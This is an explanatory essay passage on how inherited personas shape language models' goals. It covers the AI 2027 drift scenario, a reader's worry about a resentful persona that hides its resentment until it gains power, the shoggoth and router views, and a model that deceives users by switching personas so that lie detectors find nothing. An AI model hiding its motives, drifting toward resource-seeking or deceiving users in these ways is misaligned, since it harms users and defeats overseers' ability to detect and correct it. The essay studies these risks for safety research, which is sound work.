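Inherited traits have survived the post-training that researchers have examined so far. The persona directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found early in pretraining still steered the finished model, and the benefits of Kutasov and colleagues' constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But developers now use much more post-training, and Marks and colleagues expect that a large enough increase would give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no persona. They also say that the persona selection model didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though this is an impression they haven't tested by measurement.

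They are less sure about their other argument, that personas are an easy way to fit the training data. That argument might fail if developers trained models for work unlike anything a person does, such as interpreting genomic data directly or running hundreds of factories at once. Most assistants still work mainly in human language, which keeps human characters useful.

A persona could also change gradually without anything replacing it. In an online discussion of the essay by Marks and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to *AI 2027*, a forecast he co-wrote, which describes how this might happen. In the forecast, a model first learns to be helpful, harmless and honest. Long training on difficult tasks then changes what these words mean to it, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as dishonest. Gathering resources begins as a way to help users and later becomes a goal in itself.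 Marks asked whether the result would share an origin with the assistant, as one mammal's forelimb does with another's, but look less and less like any character in the pretraining text.

If so, knowing where a goal came from would gradually become less useful for predicting it. A whale's flipper has the bones of a forelimb, but someone who knew only the forelimbs of land mammals would not have predicted how whales swim. The forecast is a scenario and is not based on observing this drift in a model.

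*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a blog post, argues that even a persona with decent values now would probably end up with different ones if it became far more intelligent than people. Human writing contains no real examples of such a system, so a model would have to extrapolate from the characters it knows. It would do so under training that consists largely of solving problems for reward, which is not how people would choose to grow wiser. One reader replied that training wouldn't suddenly leave the old character behind when the model passed some level of intelligence, and that motives strengthened all along would mostly persist. The reader was more worried that a character resentful from the start would keep that inherited resentment and stop hiding it once it had enough power.

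### What might lie behind the assistant?

How much inherited goals matter also depends on whether the assistant persona is the only thing in the model that has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. One extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, in which the network is itself an agent with alien aims and plays the assistant only because doing so is useful. Human associations would then apply only to the persona. They would predict the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations but could fail without warning if the network had a reason to stop playing the assistant.

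At the other extreme, the network resembles an operating system, or a neutral simulator in which the assistant is a simulated person, and has no aims of its own. All the model's goals belong to its personas, and those goals should generalize much as they would in a person of that kind. Post-training can still add simple mechanisms, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but these don't amount to a new agent.

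An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. If a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged, for example, the router might switch to another persona whenever a user seems bored. The model as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it. Each reply would follow human associations, but the overall goal would come from the reward. Marks and colleagues expect such a goal to be fairly predictable from the training, but the router might not work well in situations very different from its training.

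A model might also inherit plots. For example, it might represent the assistant as a character in a story where a decent person slowly becomes corrupt. The assistant would have no intention of turning bad, so a developer who examined only its current values would find nothing wrong. But the model would have inherited an expectation about what happens to such characters, and that expectation could affect its behaviour much as a goal would.

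When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. A base model might do the same. This is some evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth, because the network showed no sign of its own agenda once the assistant was absent.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Claude would have to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin came up heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, Claude consistently favoured the result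 that led to the task it preferred. The base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

We wouldn't expect a pure text predictor to favour heads, so post-training evidently changed more than what the assistant says. But each view of the network can explain the result. The network itself might have acquired the assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view would suggest. It might have learned to expect stories in which events turn out as the assistant wants. Or the assistant's traits might affect everything the model writes, which could happen even if the network is a neutral simulator. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence strongly favours any of these explanations.

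Work on personas has a wider problem with explanations that could fit any result. In the same online discussion, a critic of Marks and colleagues argued that their model could have explained the opposite of emergent misalignment just as well. If training on insecure code had not made language models malicious, defenders could have said that most people who write such code are merely careless. Marks replied that the security holes in the training data looked deliberate. The critic disagreed, but admitted that the experiment with old bird names was harder to dismiss, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

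The pictures make different predictions in some cases. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Either way, it would give the same answers about the Olympics. If human associations govern how traits spread, a lying Alice should become less honest about other subjects too. A model that switched to Bob would deceive its users without any of its characters lying. It would therefore have no dishonest trait to spread, and a search for signs of lying inside the network might find nothing.
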